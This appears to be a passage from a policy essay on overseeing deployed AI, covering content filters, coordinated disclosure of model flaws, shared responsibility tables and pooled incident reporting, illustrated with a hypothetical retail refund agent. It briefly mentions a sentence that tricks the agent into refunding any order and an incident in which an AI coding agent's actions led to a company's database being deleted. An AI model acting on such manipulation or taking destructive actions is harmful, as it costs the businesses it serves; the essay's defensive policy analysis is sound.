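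Requiring content filters by default is easier to justify for a toy than for every product, because a hospital or a security company may need to discuss subjects that a general filter blocks. The think tank cites Microsoft's procedure, which requires customers to apply before weakening certain safeguards. This seems a workable compromise. The retailer would lose little by keeping the filter on, but the filter wouldn't catch a polite request with the wrong order number.

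Neither filters nor user reports would have been much use against the spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025, because the attackers ran their own deployment and had no customers who might complain. The outsiders with evidence were the organisations they attacked, so a reporting channel should also accept reports from people who have never used the product.

### Disclosing flaws that affect many companies

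Someone who finds a security hole in software usually tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes the details. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, want a similar system for flaws in general-purpose AI, including flaws unrelated to security. They propose a standard form for reports, programmes at AI companies that accept these reports and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a centre that passes reports on to every company a flaw may affect.

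The centre matters most for products built on another company's model. Suppose a tester finds a sentence that makes the retailer's agent refund any order. The cause could be the retailer's instructions, the model or both, and the same sentence might work on other shops' agents. If the tester tells only the retailer, the retailer will fix its own instructions and the other shops will stay exposed.

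Providers may worry that such reports help attackers or reveal trade secrets. Keeping the reports confidential for a period, as in ordinary security work, reduces the first risk. The second risk is limited because an outside tester can report only what anyone with access to the product could find out. A harder problem is that it may be unclear when the tester should be free to publish. A company can repair a security hole and confirm the repair, but retraining a model may only make a bad answer rarer.

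Flaw reports also depend on someone finding a flaw that others can reproduce. They would work better for the teddy bear, whose problems appeared when testers talked to it, than for Anthropic's missing-token bug, which could disappear when someone repeated the same prompt.

### Agreeing in advance who watches for what

NIST found in its workshops that people often don't know who should monitor a problem or where to report it. Cloud companies have long used "shared responsibility" tables to deal with a similar question. Typically, the cloud company secures the buildings and machines, and the customer secures its own data and accounts.

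*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, applies the idea to AI. The report, written for the Partnership on AI, draws on an April 2024 workshop and covers open models, which pass through model providers, companies that adapt models, hosting services and application developers. It lists 15 measures and who should lead each. The specialists at the workshop left some roles in monitoring misuse and reporting incidents for further exploration.

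In a table for the refund agent, the retailer might be responsible for comparing refunds with delivery records, and the model provider for announcing updates and naming a contact who can look up a response ID. After a bad update, the retailer would then know the date of the change and whom to ask.

A table of responsibilities is binding only if it becomes part of a contract, and the stronger party usually writes the contract. A provider could use the table to declare the retailer responsible for everything except the provider's own servers. Public model contract terms, like those the AI Office may publish, would at least give a small company something to cite in negotiations, but so far the Act provides for them only for high-risk systems.

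Tables also omit companies that nobody thought to include. For example, an agreement between Cursor and Anthropic would not have required Railway to delay deleting PocketOS's database. Srikumar and colleagues add that when a single company controls several layers, accountability is simpler but outsiders have less insight.

### Pooling reports of incidents

A group of retailers could tell a bad model update from bad luck faster than a single retailer could. Suppose 20 retailers check every refund correctly and send a daily count of wrong ones to a shared body. If each handles 50 refund conversations a day, the group handles 1,000, of which about 10 normally go wrong. After the update, about 30 go wrong. If the body raises an alarm at 20 or more, it will raise one on about 98% of days after the update and on roughly one normal day in 300. A single retailer needed a week of data for a less reliable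 alarm.

Companies in other industries, including banking and power, exchange warnings about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed such a centre for AI. The proposal concerned threats to the security of critical infrastructure, so companies would need a different body, or one with a wider remit, to share reports of problems such as an unusual number of wrong refunds.

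Sharing would take little extra work for companies that already count their errors, but many don't. Retailers may also hesitate to tell competitors, or a body that might leak the information, how often their agents fail. But the calculation needs only the number of refunds, the number of errors, the date and the model's name, and the body could publish combined figures. California plans a similar annual summary of critical safety incidents that doesn't identify the companies.

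Fear of legal consequences is harder to remove. A count of wrong refunds could become evidence in a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer might advise against sharing it unless the law protects such reports. But if that protection were total, a company could shield a dangerous fault from the authorities by reporting it to the pool. Lawmakers could instead protect the report but leave the underlying records, such as the retailer's payment data, open to investigation.

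An attacker could also join the pool, either to learn what others have noticed or to submit false figures. Membership checks would keep out some attackers, and combined figures reveal little about how a particular fraud was detected. Detailed reports of misuse would have to be shared within a smaller group, which might not invite the retailer because it has only one odd conversation about phishing to report.
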